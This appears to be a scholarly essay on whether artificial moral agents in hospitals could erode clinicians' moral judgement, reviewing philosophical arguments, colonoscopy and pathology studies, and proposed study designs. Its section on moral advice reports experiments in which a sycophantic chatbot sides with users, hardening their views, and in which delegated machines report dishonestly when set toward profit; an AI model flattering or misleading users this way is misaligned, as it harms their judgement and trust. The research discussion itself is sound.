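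Clinicians who lack practice in moral judgement may lose the ability to notice, weigh and act on moral considerations, which philosophers call *moral deskilling*. Green, in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, credits the idea to a 2015 paper by the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Dias Duran, in *Deskilling of medical professionals*, applies it to clinicians and distinguishes it from technical deskilling, the loss of skills such as making a diagnosis. A surgeon might operate as well as ever but have forgotten how to find out whether a patient really wants the operation.

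### Vallor's argument

Vallor starts from Aristotle's view that people become good by practising. What they gain from practice includes *practical wisdom* (in Greek, *phronesis*), the ability to judge what a particular situation calls for. Her argument has five steps:

1. People acquire moral skill by repeated practice in particular activities, such as caring for someone, with feedback on how they did.
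2. Machines can take over those activities, or change them so that they no longer provide the right kind of practice.
3. People then lose moral skill, or never acquire it.
4. Virtue requires moral skill, although skill alone is not enough.
5. Handing moral work to machines can therefore weaken people's character as well as their competence.

The fourth step needs some explanation. A nurse who can tell which patients are frightened has a moral skill, but so does a con man who looks for frightened people to cheat. As Dias Duran reports, Vallor thinks a virtuous person also uses the skill reliably, out of concern for what is good. Concern isn't enough without the skill, because a kind nurse who can't recognise fear won't know which patients to comfort.

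Vallor concludes only that delegation can weaken people's moral skills, because machines may also help people develop new skills. In the twentieth century, automation made many machinists' skills less valuable but created engineering work that required different skills. Vallor thinks moral upskilling is possible too, but she saw little in the market or in culture that would bring it about.

Vallor (2011), in *Carebots and Caregivers*, had already described both possibilities for care robots. She asks not only what a robot would do for the patient but also what caring is worth to the person who provides it. If a man looks after his elderly mother and a robot takes over all of her care, he loses the chance to become more patient and perceptive by caring for her. But if lifting her exhausts him, a robot that does only the lifting may leave him with the energy to listen to her.

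The same is true of nurses. If a machine carries tablets to patients, the nurse still deals with those who refuse them, and may have more time to discuss it with them. An AMA takes over that discussion, or at least the decision about whether to have it. So Vallor's argument applies more strongly to AMAs than to most hospital machines.

### What does practice teach?

Practice can also teach people to behave badly. Aristotle observed that playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones. Practice probably made the doctors who used to keep cancer diagnoses from their patients better at evading questions. Feedback doesn't always help. A nurse who bullies an old man into taking his tablet sees him swallow it and may conclude that she handled him well.

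How much clinicians lose by giving up this work therefore depends on how much they were learning from it. Clinicians on a ward where colleagues discuss difficult refusals would lose more than a care home nurse who hurries round forty residents alone at night. If nobody was doing the work, there is no practice to lose. In the joint reply by Poulsen and colleagues, Poulsen mainly wants AMAs in places that lack carers, where this objection is weakest.

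Some losses are also worth accepting. Dias Duran says that before X-rays and CT scans, doctors were expert at recognising small changes in a patient's breathing. They came to rely on this skill less, but patients got better care. According to a review of Vallor's later book, *Technology and the Virtues*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, her emphasis on what is new can seem excessive, because technology has always shaped how people exercise their virtues. For example, air travel hasn't abolished courage, though boarding an airliner takes a different kind from steering a canoe by the stars.

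Not every machine that changes clinical work is cause for alarm. A scan replaces one way of finding a fact with a more accurate one, and the doctor still has to decide what to do about it. But if a machine also makes that decision, it isn't obvious where else she will practise making it.

Medicine already takes some decisions away from individual clinicians. A nurse may follow a protocol on when to call a doctor about a refusal, and an ethics committee may settle in advance who gets a bed. These arrangements still let staff practise moral judgement. The committee's members deliberate together, and a junior doctor can sit in and learn from them. A nurse can usually depart from a protocol if she can defend her reasons. An AMA that acts before anyone has considered the case gives staff neither opportunity.

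Protocols may have drawbacks of their own. Dias Duran describes research by Timothy Hoff on primary care doctors who had started using electronic records and clinical guidelines. The doctors' own impression was that they had less clinical knowledge, less confidence in their decisions and less trust between them and their patients, and that they were more likely to treat patients as if they were all alike. Hoff thought the doctors' responses to the technology contributed to the problem. For example, some put completing the record first and spent less time examining the patient. A hospital that told doctors to put the examination first might have had better results with the same software.

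### Judge Forer's resignation

Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman extend the worry about practice to the small judgements people make at work, such as whom to hire or lend money to. Alves and Alves (2025), in *From data to meaning*, quote their warning that artificial intelligence risks "innovating us out of moral competence" and apply it to nursing.

Their main example is Lois Forer, a judge in Pennsylvania. A man she calls Michael had lost his job, panicked about feeding his family, and robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. Sentencing guidelines recommended at least two years in prison. Forer gave him less than one and let him leave prison each day to work, so he could support his family. He served the sentence and found a new job. But the prosecution appealed, and a higher court ordered her to impose the minimum penalty. She did so and then resigned.

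Eisikovits and Feldman compare the guidelines to an algorithm because both replace a person's weighing of a particular case. The comparison helps to explain what clinicians might lose, but Forer herself did not lose the ability to judge. She left because the law would no longer let her use it. Deskilling is more likely among the judges who stayed and got used to looking up the answer in the guidelines.

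Her story supports a different objection, which doesn't depend on anyone's skill declining. For Aristotle, using practical judgement well is part of a good human life. Yang (2026) reconstructs Eisikovits and Feldman's argument on this basis in *Against Moral Deference*. If the argument is right, a nurse loses something valuable when a machine takes over her moral decisions, even if it makes them all correctly and she keeps the skill to make them herself.

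Patients have little reason to accept worse decisions so that their nurses can have more fulfilling work. They do have reason to care if, like Forer, good nurses leave. But the guidelines had a purpose, because a judge who can be merciful to Michael can also be harsh to someone else. Eisikovits and Feldman accept that algorithms may be fairer than people, and ask only for a serious public discussion of whether the fairness is worth what people would lose.

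### Would it be perverse to keep practising?

Formosa and Ryan agree that it would be a mistake to let moral skills waste away, but think it would be "morally perverse" to refuse to create better moral decision-makers just so that people can keep making worse decisions themselves. They say that people should give up driving if driverless cars become much safer than human drivers, and that the same may be true of some moral decisions.

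This reply is persuasive from the patient's point of view. If the machine would treat the old man better, he can fairly object to being used to give a nurse practice. But the reply assumes that the machine is better, which nobody has shown for difficult medical cases.

Medicine doesn't always give patients the best available decision-maker. Junior doctors perform procedures under supervision, even though a consultant would do them slightly better, because future patients will need doctors who can do them. A hospital could similarly have clinicians make some moral decisions themselves, even if a machine would make them better, so that they keep the skill.

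Suppose, for illustration, that a hospital service deals with 1,000 refusals of treatment a year, and that nurses mishandle 6% of them and an AMA 4%. If the AMA handles all of them, it makes 40 mistakes. If nurses handle 100 for practice, they make 6 mistakes and the AMA makes 36, so the practice leads to two more mistakes a year. Now suppose that nurses who never practise come to mishandle 12%, and that the AMA breaks down for one month each year. Of the roughly 83 refusals in that month, unpractised nurses would mishandle about ten and practised nurses about five. On these figures, the practice prevents more mistakes than it causes.

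Formosa and Ryan also argue that AMAs would leave people many other chances to exercise moral skill. People would still have relationships, decide how to live, and read novels. They could also explore moral problems in video games and other virtual settings, where mistakes hurt nobody.

Whether this would keep a nurse competent depends on how far moral skill carries over from one activity to another. Eisikovits and Feldman suggest that using less judgement at work may weaken it at home. But if skill carries over that easily, practice at home should also help at work, which favours Formosa and Ryan. If skill doesn't carry over easily, a nurse who stops dealing with refusals may remain a wise friend and mother while getting worse at recognising a patient who is afraid of choking. Her character would then suffer less than Vallor feared, but the patient would still be worse off.

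A nurse could practise the particular skill in a good simulation. An actor could play the old man, refuse the tablet for a hidden reason, and then tell the nurse how she had made him feel. Patients rarely give such frank feedback, so for some purposes the simulation might be better than the ward. It would work less well for situations that its designers hadn't imagined.

### Does responsibility keep people thinking?

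Yang argues that AMAs need not undermine practical wisdom and could even help people develop it. On Yang's reading of Aristotle, agents are responsible for an action only if they control it and know what they are doing. An advanced machine might have enough control, but it couldn't fully grasp what matters morally in a situation, because that takes feelings such as fear, pity and shame. So the machine can't bear responsibility, and people must. Since they have to answer for the result, they have a strong incentive to keep thinking.

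Yang describes two ways people might then improve. In a committee that allocates organs for transplant, a machine could compile the medical data, point out inconsistencies and find similar cases. The members would have more time for questions such as how to weigh the length of a patient's life against its quality. Whenever the machine's conclusion differed from theirs, they would also have to examine its reasoning and their own.

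In both examples, people make the final decision. Yang defines an AMA as a machine that can choose its own ethical standards and act on them, but recommends using it as an adviser. The argument therefore gives some support to using machines as moral advisers, but doesn't show that clinicians would keep their moral judgement if the machine acted alone. If the home-care machine responds to every refusal itself, the nurse never reaches a conclusion that could differ from the machine's.

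Even for advisers, the fact that people are responsible doesn't show that they will think, as the argument predicts. If the allegations against Cigna are true, its doctors were formally responsible for refusing claims but spent about a second on each. Responsibility can even encourage people to defer, because a doctor who follows a machine and turns out to be wrong can say that she used the tool her hospital bought, while one who wrongly overrules it has to explain why she ignored it.

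Yang considers a version of this problem from the philosopher Albert Borgmann. Someone who comes home tired may know that a walk would do him good, but still sit down in front of the television with a beer. Yang replies that moral decisions have higher stakes than an evening walk, so people will make more effort. That may be true of the withdrawal case, where the doctors know that a life depends on their decision, but it is less convincing when a clinician is dealing with the tenth refused tablet of a busy shift.

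Yang's other reason for keeping people in charge is that mistakes accumulate. If mistakes are independent and later judgements don't correct earlier ones, a machine that is right about 95% of individual judgements would get five in a row right only about 77% of the time, and ten in a row less than 60%. A nurse with the same accuracy would have the same problem, so the calculation isn't a reason to prefer her unless she is better at noticing her mistakes.

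### Herzog's moral calculator

People who keep practising moral judgement might still come to judge more narrowly. Herzog (2021) separates this worry from deskilling in *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*. He imagines a *moral calculator*, a device that helps people think through a moral problem, for example by asking relevant questions. It can justify its answers but usually doesn't act on them. This makes it a moral adviser, though Herzog counts it as an early form of AMA.

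The term "moral calculator" comes from a hopeful comparison with pocket calculators, which haven't ruined people's arithmetic. Herzog cites evidence that pupils who received special teaching with them became better at mental calculation and at solving real problems. A moral calculator might likewise save people effort on routine questions and free them to think about harder ones.

Herzog thinks the comparison with calculators fails. People defined the rules of arithmetic, and anyone who doubts a calculator's answer can look them up and redo the sum. People have no agreed set of moral rules to check against, so a moral calculator's bias could go undetected for a long time. A moral calculator may also gather its own information, whereas an ordinary one uses only the numbers someone types in. The information a moral calculator gathers will be limited to what software can collect and represent,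 and busy people are unlikely to check whether it has left out something important.

METHAD shows what such a limit could be like, because its questions largely leave out the motives of a patient's relatives. If a hospital used METHAD for every decision about withdrawing treatment, its doctors would still discuss autonomy and harm, and might become very good at it. But they might gradually stop asking whether a son who wants to end his mother's treatment stands to inherit her house.

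Herzog says narrowing requires three conditions. People must use the same few products on a large scale. They must use them to save time, and therefore check them less. And the products must replace conversations in which someone might have raised a different consideration. He finds the first two plausible and admits the third is speculative.

He also imagines software that copies one person's moral views. A chief executive might buy it to increase her "moral efficiency", his term for the number of decisions made according to her values. In a hospital, software that copies the medical director's views could decide cases on every ward at night. Human deputies would sometimes tell the director that she was wrong, but software that copies her views would have no basis for disagreeing with her.

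Regulation might not solve the problem. If regulators required every moral calculator to use one approved ethical framework, they might keep out the worst products while making the rest more alike. Herzog does not object to research on AMAs but favours a moratorium on their practical use until citizens, politicians and scientists have agreed on rules.

Even without computers, clinicians' moral thinking can be narrow, because many learn the same few principles from the same textbook and some never look further. A tool narrows their thinking only if it leaves out considerations they would otherwise have discussed. If a language model's output mentioned the son's motives, it might broaden the discussion on a ward where nobody had thought of them. The danger would come later, if the doctors began to assume that anything missing from the output didn't matter.

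### Losing a skill and never learning it

An experienced nurse who stops dealing with refusals loses her skill at it. Students who qualify after the machine arrives may never acquire that skill because the machine did the work from the start, a problem called *never-skilling*.

According to Alves and Alves, nurses normally learn judgement through a kind of apprenticeship. A mentor shows the student what to notice, how to make sense of it and how to respond, and the two reflect on it together afterwards. A system that just supplies the answer can cut this process short. Alves and Alves also fear that expert nurses will lose skill because they would have fewer chances to think carefully about particular patients, rather than because they would forget facts.

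Experienced nurses can remember exercising good judgement, so they may notice that they are getting slower or less sure. A few weeks of supervised practice might restore much of what they have lost. A student who learns with the machine has no such memory, and may think that responding to a patient's refusal means reading the machine's log. She would need full training rather than a refresher.

Never-skilling can also remain hidden for years. Suppose a hospital has 40 nurses, and each year the four longest-serving ones leave and four new graduates replace them. If an AMA starts handling all refusals today, then after five years half the nurses will still have experience of handling refusals themselves, and new colleagues can ask them for advice. After ten years, no nurse will have that experience, so nobody will be able to advise or teach new colleagues from it.

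Yang accepts that people may need routine practice to develop practical wisdom, and would not let children rely heavily on AMAs. Yang thinks adults already have this ability and can go back to doing the work themselves whenever they need to sharpen it. But a 20-year-old student nurse has never decided whether to accept a patient's refusal, so in learning to make such decisions she is more like the children Yang describes than the adults.

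### Who can supervise the machine?

Hospitals often propose to make a risky machine safe by having a clinician supervise it. This is a problem if supervising the machine requires the same skill that clinicians lose by using it.

Suppose the home-care machine settles 980 of the 1,000 refusals it handles each year and refers the 20 hardest to a nurse. Before it arrived, she learned from ordinary cases what a settled decision sounds like, so she could recognise when something was different. Now she sees only the 20 hard cases. She is also supposed to check the other 980 decisions for mistakes, which takes at least as much skill as making the decisions herself. If she is out of practice, she may show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output against one's own better evidence.

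Sensible limits on the machine can make this worse. If it leaves ethically disputed cases to people, as the Andersons recommend in the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, clinicians will face the cases that require the most judgement with less practice on easier ones. A simple program that isn't an AMA also reduces practice if it assigns beds by a committee's policy and leaves unusual cases to a doctor. But the doctor can at least read the policy and the reasons for it, and follow how it applies to each patient.

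A machine that never needed supervision would avoid the problem, but a hospital would need very good evidence before it stopped supervising one. Without that evidence, it has to keep some clinicians in practice by leaving them a share of the ordinary cases or training them in simulations. Any comparison between the machine and the nurses it would relieve should include the cost of doing this.

The hospital may also struggle to tell when its supervisors have stopped being useful. It can check whether a doctor is getting worse at reading scans by comparing her diagnoses with what surgeons later find. Moral decisions rarely have such a check, so the hospital may look at how often the nurses agree with the machine. Suppose they agree with it about 80% of refusals in the first year and 95% in the fifth. The machine may have improved, as its manufacturer may say, or the nurses may have adopted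 its way of deciding cases.

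## Is there evidence of moral deskilling?

Philosophers have explained how machines could weaken clinicians' moral judgement, but hardly anyone has tested whether they do. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, warn that clinicians who rely too much on technology may become less able to notice when a machine's suggestion conflicts with a patient's interests. But their source is a mostly philosophical paper by Dias Duran, and they acknowledge that systematic evidence on any kind of deskilling by AI in health care is limited. The idea is well established despite the limited evidence. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, reports that other authors list moral deskilling as one of five kinds of deskilling.

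General research on technology and thinking doesn't fill the gap. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) collected 584 empirical papers, but only 21 were about AI. Those 21 mostly concern abilities such as critical thinking and creativity, and they rely heavily on self-reports. Self-reports are a poor way to study moral judgement, because a nurse who has stopped noticing that patients are frightened won't report it. The review also left out papers that neither found nor proposed any harm, so it can't show how often technology is harmless. For older devices, Žnidarič and colleagues cite broad reviews which found that fears of "digital dementia" were vastly overstated.

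### Do doctors get worse at finding polyps?

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The software was on some days and off on others, so the researchers could see how the doctors performed without it.

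Researchers compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before AI software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who averaged nearly 28 years' experience, performed both sets. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of skill loss after exposure to AI.

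A fall of six points is worrying, since doctors who find more adenomas prevent more cancers. But Poland also suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have hurried, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, though they couldn't adjust for every difference between the patients.

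Another reason for caution is that doctors also found adenomas in a smaller share of the AI-assisted examinations (25.3%) than of those done before they had any software (28.4%). The difference could be due to chance. But if the software helps, as many randomised trials suggest, one would expect a rise, so perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the explanation that the doctors had become worse and the software only partly made up for it, but their data fit both explanations.

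Even if AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors still did 648 colonoscopies without the software in those three months, only about a fifth fewer than before, and a doctor with 28 years of experience is unlikely to lose the skill that quickly. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to help become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. That would endanger patients, but it is a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill, and might end soon after the hospital removed the software.

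#### The Norwegian trial

A later trial tested roughly that possibility. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones:

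| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (on days when it was off) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (after its removal) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (after its removal) |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software, and neither group was significantly better or worse after they stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect may be temporary, because the researchers measured the Polish doctors' unassisted work while those doctors were still using AI on other days.

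The Norwegian result doesn't rule out deskilling. It is compatible with a fall of about five points among the experienced doctors. These doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may have largely ignored it, in which case they wouldn't have come to depend on it. The less experienced doctors would normally have improved over the 17 months or so between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

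There is also a little evidence about doctors who learn with AI from the start. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with computer-aided detection did better in their later colonoscopies. This is the opposite of never-skilling, but with only six doctors, talent could easily explain the difference.

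These findings don't transfer directly to moral judgement. Software that marks a polyp shows the trainee where to look, and a laboratory later confirms what the polyp was. A home-care machine that handles a patient's refusal by itself shows the nurse nothing. She might lose more skill than the colonoscopists did, or less, because she still makes moral judgements with her colleagues and family. We can't determine which from the colonoscopy studies.

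### Accepting a machine's mistakes

Studies of automation bias bear more directly on the worry about supervision, because they test whether experts accept a machine's output against their better judgement. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 trained pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the staff repeated the task on the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had ten seconds per image for half the images.

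The AI made pathologists' estimates more accurate on average, but pathologists often need to know only whether a sample is above 25%, the level one kind of genetic test requires. Of the 560 assisted estimates, 67 moved to the AI's side of that threshold. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one. The researchers put the rate of automation bias at about 7% (38 out of 560).

That figure may understate or overstate how easily a machine misleads experts. It is too low in that the AI was right about many of the 560, so it couldn't have misled anyone on those. It may be too high because estimates of this kind are known to vary widely, and some people would have changed their answers after two weeks even without AI. Nobody did the second round unaided, so the experiment can't separate the AI's effect from this ordinary variation.

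There were 19 of these mistakes both with and without time pressure, but time pressure seemed to make them larger. The mistaken estimates were off by an average of 19 points without the countdown and 28 points with it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a further analysis of the same experiment, found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the person's own first estimate did. More experienced staff relied less on the AI's estimate, as did those who had been more confident when working alone.

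An AI can also mislead clinicians by agreeing with them. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* reports work by Rosenbacke and colleagues which found that clinicians tend to be uncritical when an AI confirms their first opinion. This leads to "false confirmation" errors in an estimated 5% to 30% of decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are. Showing the system's reasoning made little difference. If moral advice works the same way, a doctor already inclined to override a patient's refusal may stop thinking about it once the AI agrees with her.

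But clinicians don't always defer to AI. The pathology staff mostly kept their own answers when the AI contradicted them. Germenis describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors who could consult a language model did no better than doctors with ordinary resources, although the model alone did better than both groups. Those doctors would apparently have done better if they had followed the model more often.

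The 38 mistakes were counted as automation bias rather than deskilling because the same people had answered correctly by themselves two weeks earlier, so they had the skill but failed to use it. The experiment adds to the case against AMAs by showing that a supervisor may fail to correct a machine long before she has lost any ability, particularly when she has ten seconds to decide. It can't show how five years of such work would affect her.

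### Moral advice and dishonest instructions

Some experiments do concern morality. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked 767 Americans whether it is right to kill one person to save five. Each participant first read an argument for or against by ChatGPT, which had argued both ways on different occasions. Participants tended to agree with the argument they had read, even if they knew a chatbot had written it. Yet 80% said the argument had not affected their answer.

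That experiment used an early chatbot and an artificial dilemma. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025), people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot readily took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

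Both experiments show influence, which need not involve any loss of skill. A nurse who changes her mind about a refusal after talking to a colleague may even have gained some. To show deskilling, the researchers would have had to give people a new problem months later, without a chatbot, and find that they handled it worse than people who had never used one. The second experiment comes a little closer, because someone who keeps returning to a flattering adviser might slowly lose the habit of considering the other side. But it measured people's stated intentions shortly after a conversation.

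Delegating a task can affect people's conduct as well as their opinions. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the number they reported after a die roll, so they could earn more by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the roll themselves. Other participants had a machine report for them and only set its goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, and fewer than a fifth chose full honesty.

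This could happen in a hospital. A manager who would never tell a nurse to ignore frightened patients might set a home-care machine to "avoid unnecessary calls" and not ask which calls it was leaving out. But the participants in the experiment presumably knew what an honest report was. Delegation gave them a comfortable way to avoid making one, and the experiment doesn't show that they were worse at telling right from wrong afterwards, or more likely to lie in person.

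### Medical training without machines

If students who trained with an AMA reasoned less well about ethics at the end than at the beginning, researchers couldn't attribute the decline to the machine without knowing how students do without one. The evidence on students who train without one is not very encouraging either.

Patenaude, Niyonsenga and Fafard tested medical students in Quebec when they started their training and again after three years (*Changes in students' moral development during medical school*, 2003). They scored the students' moral reasoning on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages, which run from avoiding punishment up to applying universal principles. Of the 54 students who took both tests, 39 stayed at about the same stage, eight rose and seven fell. The average stage did not change, but a finer score showed a small, statistically significant decline. Students might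 have been expected to improve over three years of higher education.

*Regression of Moral Reasoning during Medical Education* (Hren, Marušić and Marušić, 2011) found that medical students in Croatia relied less on general principles and more on existing rules once they began clinical work. It suggested that hospital hierarchy might partly explain the change, since students learn to do what senior doctors do.

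These students had no AI to rely on, so practice among patients doesn't reliably improve moral reasoning, or at least not the kind that such tests measure. The tests are biased, though, because they give students no credit for learning to sit down and ask an old man what worries him. Carol Gilligan, another psychologist, argued that Kohlberg's stages undervalue care for particular people. Some students may also rely more on rules because they have seen why hospitals have them.

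A study that only compares students' scores before and after training with a machine can overstate the machine's effect. If scores fell from 50 to 46 in that group, the whole four-point drop would seem to be due to the machine. But if scores also fell from 50 to 47 among similar students who trained without one, the machine would account for only one point.

### A study that could settle it

A good study would randomly assign whole wards or care homes, because a nurse can't avoid the effects of a machine that works on her ward. In some, an AMA would decide how to respond to patients' refusals. Others would have a machine that gave moral advice but left the decision to the nurse, a simple device that called her after every refusal, or no new machine. Including the simple device would help to show whether any harm came from giving up moral decisions or just from having another machine around.

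Every nurse would take the same tests before the machines arrived and each year afterwards, always with the machine switched off. A written test of moral reasoning would allow comparison with the older studies of students, but the nurse would know from the question that there is a moral problem to solve. *Moral sensitivity*, the ability to notice the problem, needs a different test. An actor could play a patient who refuses a tablet because he is afraid of choking, but admits this only if someone asks. Whether the nurse finds out is a matter of fact, so the assessors could record it without agreeing on an ethical theory. They shouldn't know which kind of ward she comes from.

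Suppose 60% of nurses normally find out, and researchers want to detect a fall to 50%. They need about 385 nurses in each group by the usual formula. Nurses on the same ward influence one another, which might raise that to 560. If a tenth of the nurses leave each year, the study has to start with about 950 in each group to have enough left after five years, or about 3,800 in all.

After the five years, the researchers should take the machines away for a few months and repeat the tests. A nurse who soon did as well as before would have been inattentive or out of practice, as the Polish colonoscopists may have been. If she still did badly, that would be much better evidence that she had lost the skill.

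Such a study would be expensive, and it would need an AMA that was already safe enough to use on patients for years. Hospitals could start with moral advisers, since clinicians can already consult chatbots. A hospital planning to introduce an adviser could test its staff before, during and after a trial period, much as Pedersen and colleagues did with colonoscopy, while a similar hospital without one ran the same tests. This would take months rather than years and would detect a large effect on experienced staff. It would reveal little about students, who have no earlier skill to measure. For them, researchers would have to compare people who trained with and without the machine, a few years after they had qualified.

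## When would building one be acceptable?

A hospital offered an AMA next year will have to decide whether to use it based on existing evidence, because it can't wait for a five-year study of its nurses. Philosophers who have considered these machines would give it very different advice.

### Four positions

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give the most restrictive advice, which is to use only safe machines. They also want a moratorium on selling AMAs. They hold both positions because they think ethical reasoning adds nothing important to what a robot can do.

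Herzog objects mainly to the timing. He allows that machines might eventually improve people's moral reasoning, and he thinks research does little harm if scientists document its limits. But he would keep early versions out of practical use, partly because they could narrow moral thought and partly because of how companies would design them. He expects companies, which have to please their customers, to look for the most profitable decision that is still legal, and he calls this "a race to the ethical bottom". If the law let a machine wait twelve hours before reporting a missed tablet, for example, a care home that wanted to save on nurses would prefer a machine that always waited the full twelve, although a conscientious nurse might ring a doctor much sooner.

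Others would let machines advise but not decide. Lara and Deckers, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2019), argue that moral judgement requires an emotional sensitivity that computers lack. They imagine a man who eats mussels and is about to boil some unfamiliar animals that look like them. The animals say "cook me", and he might be so touched that he changes his mind. A computer, they argue, would go on treating the animals as mussels, because its designers specified in advance which facts matter. The example is less convincing now, because a language model would surely remark that the animals had spoken. Lara and Deckers could still reply that remarking on this is different from being moved by it.

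They also fear that moral progress would stop if people obeyed machines. If nineteenth-century hospitals had owned such a machine, it would have applied that century's views about women, and people who always obeyed it would never have challenged those views.

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* also keeps decisions with clinicians, drawing on the bioethicist Edmund Pellegrino. He held that a clinician must ask what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. A machine can help find the diagnosis and list the treatments, but deciding what should be done takes practical wisdom. But the paper also holds that a clinician who rejects an accurate tool without justification fails in her professional duty. *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making*, a 2026 review, describes much the same division of labour in medicine, where physicians make the value judgements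 and authorise the treatment.

Formosa and Ryan are the least restrictive. They would let AMAs act in some settings where a person can't reasonably make the decision, and they prefer machines that advise people for many decisions that aren't urgent. But they are more cautious about medicine than about driverless cars, because care work involves vulnerable people and exercises important moral skills. They report a worry that care robots could become an excuse for neglecting lonely old people. They also say that somebody still has to work out systematically when to leave people out of a machine's moral decisions.

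The order from strict to permissive does not hold for advisory software. Herzog counts even software that only asks questions as a moral calculator, so he would keep it out of practical use for now. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept software such as Corti, which only informs a person's decision. A hospital that followed them might therefore be able to use METHAD, but one that followed Herzog could not.

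### What the disagreement turns on

Formosa and Ryan's argument is strongest when there is no time to ask anyone what to do, but in those cases there is also no time for anyone to overrule the machine. People can only set limits on it beforehand and correct its mistakes afterwards, so whether building it is acceptable depends largely on whether those mistakes can be corrected.

If the doctors keep the woman on her ventilator, they can still stop tomorrow, whereas stopping today is final. But a week on a ventilator she would have refused is also a harm that nobody can undo, so keeping options open is not enough to justify a machine's choice.

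An AMA would be most useful where people share the same values but cases vary too much for a rule. If people disagree about what is right, a machine that acts alone imposes one side's answer. When they agree completely, they can often write the answer down as a rule, which a machine can follow without moral reasoning. The refusal case partly fits this description, because most clinicians agree that they should respect a lucid patient's settled decision but find it hard to recognise one.

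Someone also has to be able to give the patient reasons for a decision. This is easier with EthEl's readable rule than with a language model, whose explanation may not describe how it reached its answer.

Clinicians need competence, time and permission to overrule a machine. In the lawsuit over nH Predict, the plaintiffs allege that staff had the competence but risked dismissal if they departed from the forecast. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* proposes five requirements to prevent this. Clinical judgement must come first, nobody may force clinicians to use automation, people must be able to trace and understand the system's outputs, patients must know about the AI, and clinicians must keep the final authority. The paper also cites Kempt and Nagel's argument that an AI's second opinion moves the work of deliberation without removing it. A doctor who disagrees with the machine must work out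 which of them is wrong, and she can't really overrule it if the hospital gives her only ten seconds to do so.

Finally, clinicians need enough ordinary cases to stay competent. They would still have plenty if a machine handled a tenth of the refusals on a ward, but none if it handled them all.

The three cases differ on nearly all of these conditions:

| | Refusal case | Bed case | Withdrawal case |
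|---|---|---|---|
| Is there time to ask a person? | Usually hours | Usually, with staff nearby | Often days |
| Can someone undo a mistake? | Often, with a later visit | Rarely | Not after stopping |
| Do people agree on the values? | Broadly, if he is lucid | Not on lives against years | Only in some cases |
| Can someone give reasons? | Yes, if the rule is readable | Yes, if there is a published policy | Yes, if the doctors make up their own minds |
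| Can a competent person overrule? | Mostly afterwards | Before anyone moves a patient | Before anything happens |
| Do clinicians keep practising? | Not if the machine takes every refusal | Partly, if they take unusual cases | Yes, if they still deliberate |

The positions are closest on the withdrawal case, where none supports letting a machine turn off the ventilator, since the doctors have time to think and can't reverse the result. They differ on whether and how the doctors should consult an artificial moral adviser. Formosa and Ryan would welcome one, Lara and Deckers would want it to ask questions, and Herzog would tell the hospital to wait.

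In the bed case, both sides could agree on a simple program that applies a committee's policy, provided a doctor approves each choice. They disagree about cases the policy doesn't cover. Formosa and Ryan think a robotic triage nurse should eventually weigh such cases itself, while those who favour advisers would always give them to a clinician. In an intensive-care unit, the disagreement makes little practical difference because a clinician is nearly always there.

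The three positions differ most on the refusal case. A hospital that wanted only safe machines could install a device that calls the nurse after every refusal. A hospital that allowed machines to advise could have the machine tell her what the old man said and ask whether he had seemed frightened. Formosa and Ryan would let the machine decide whether to call her.

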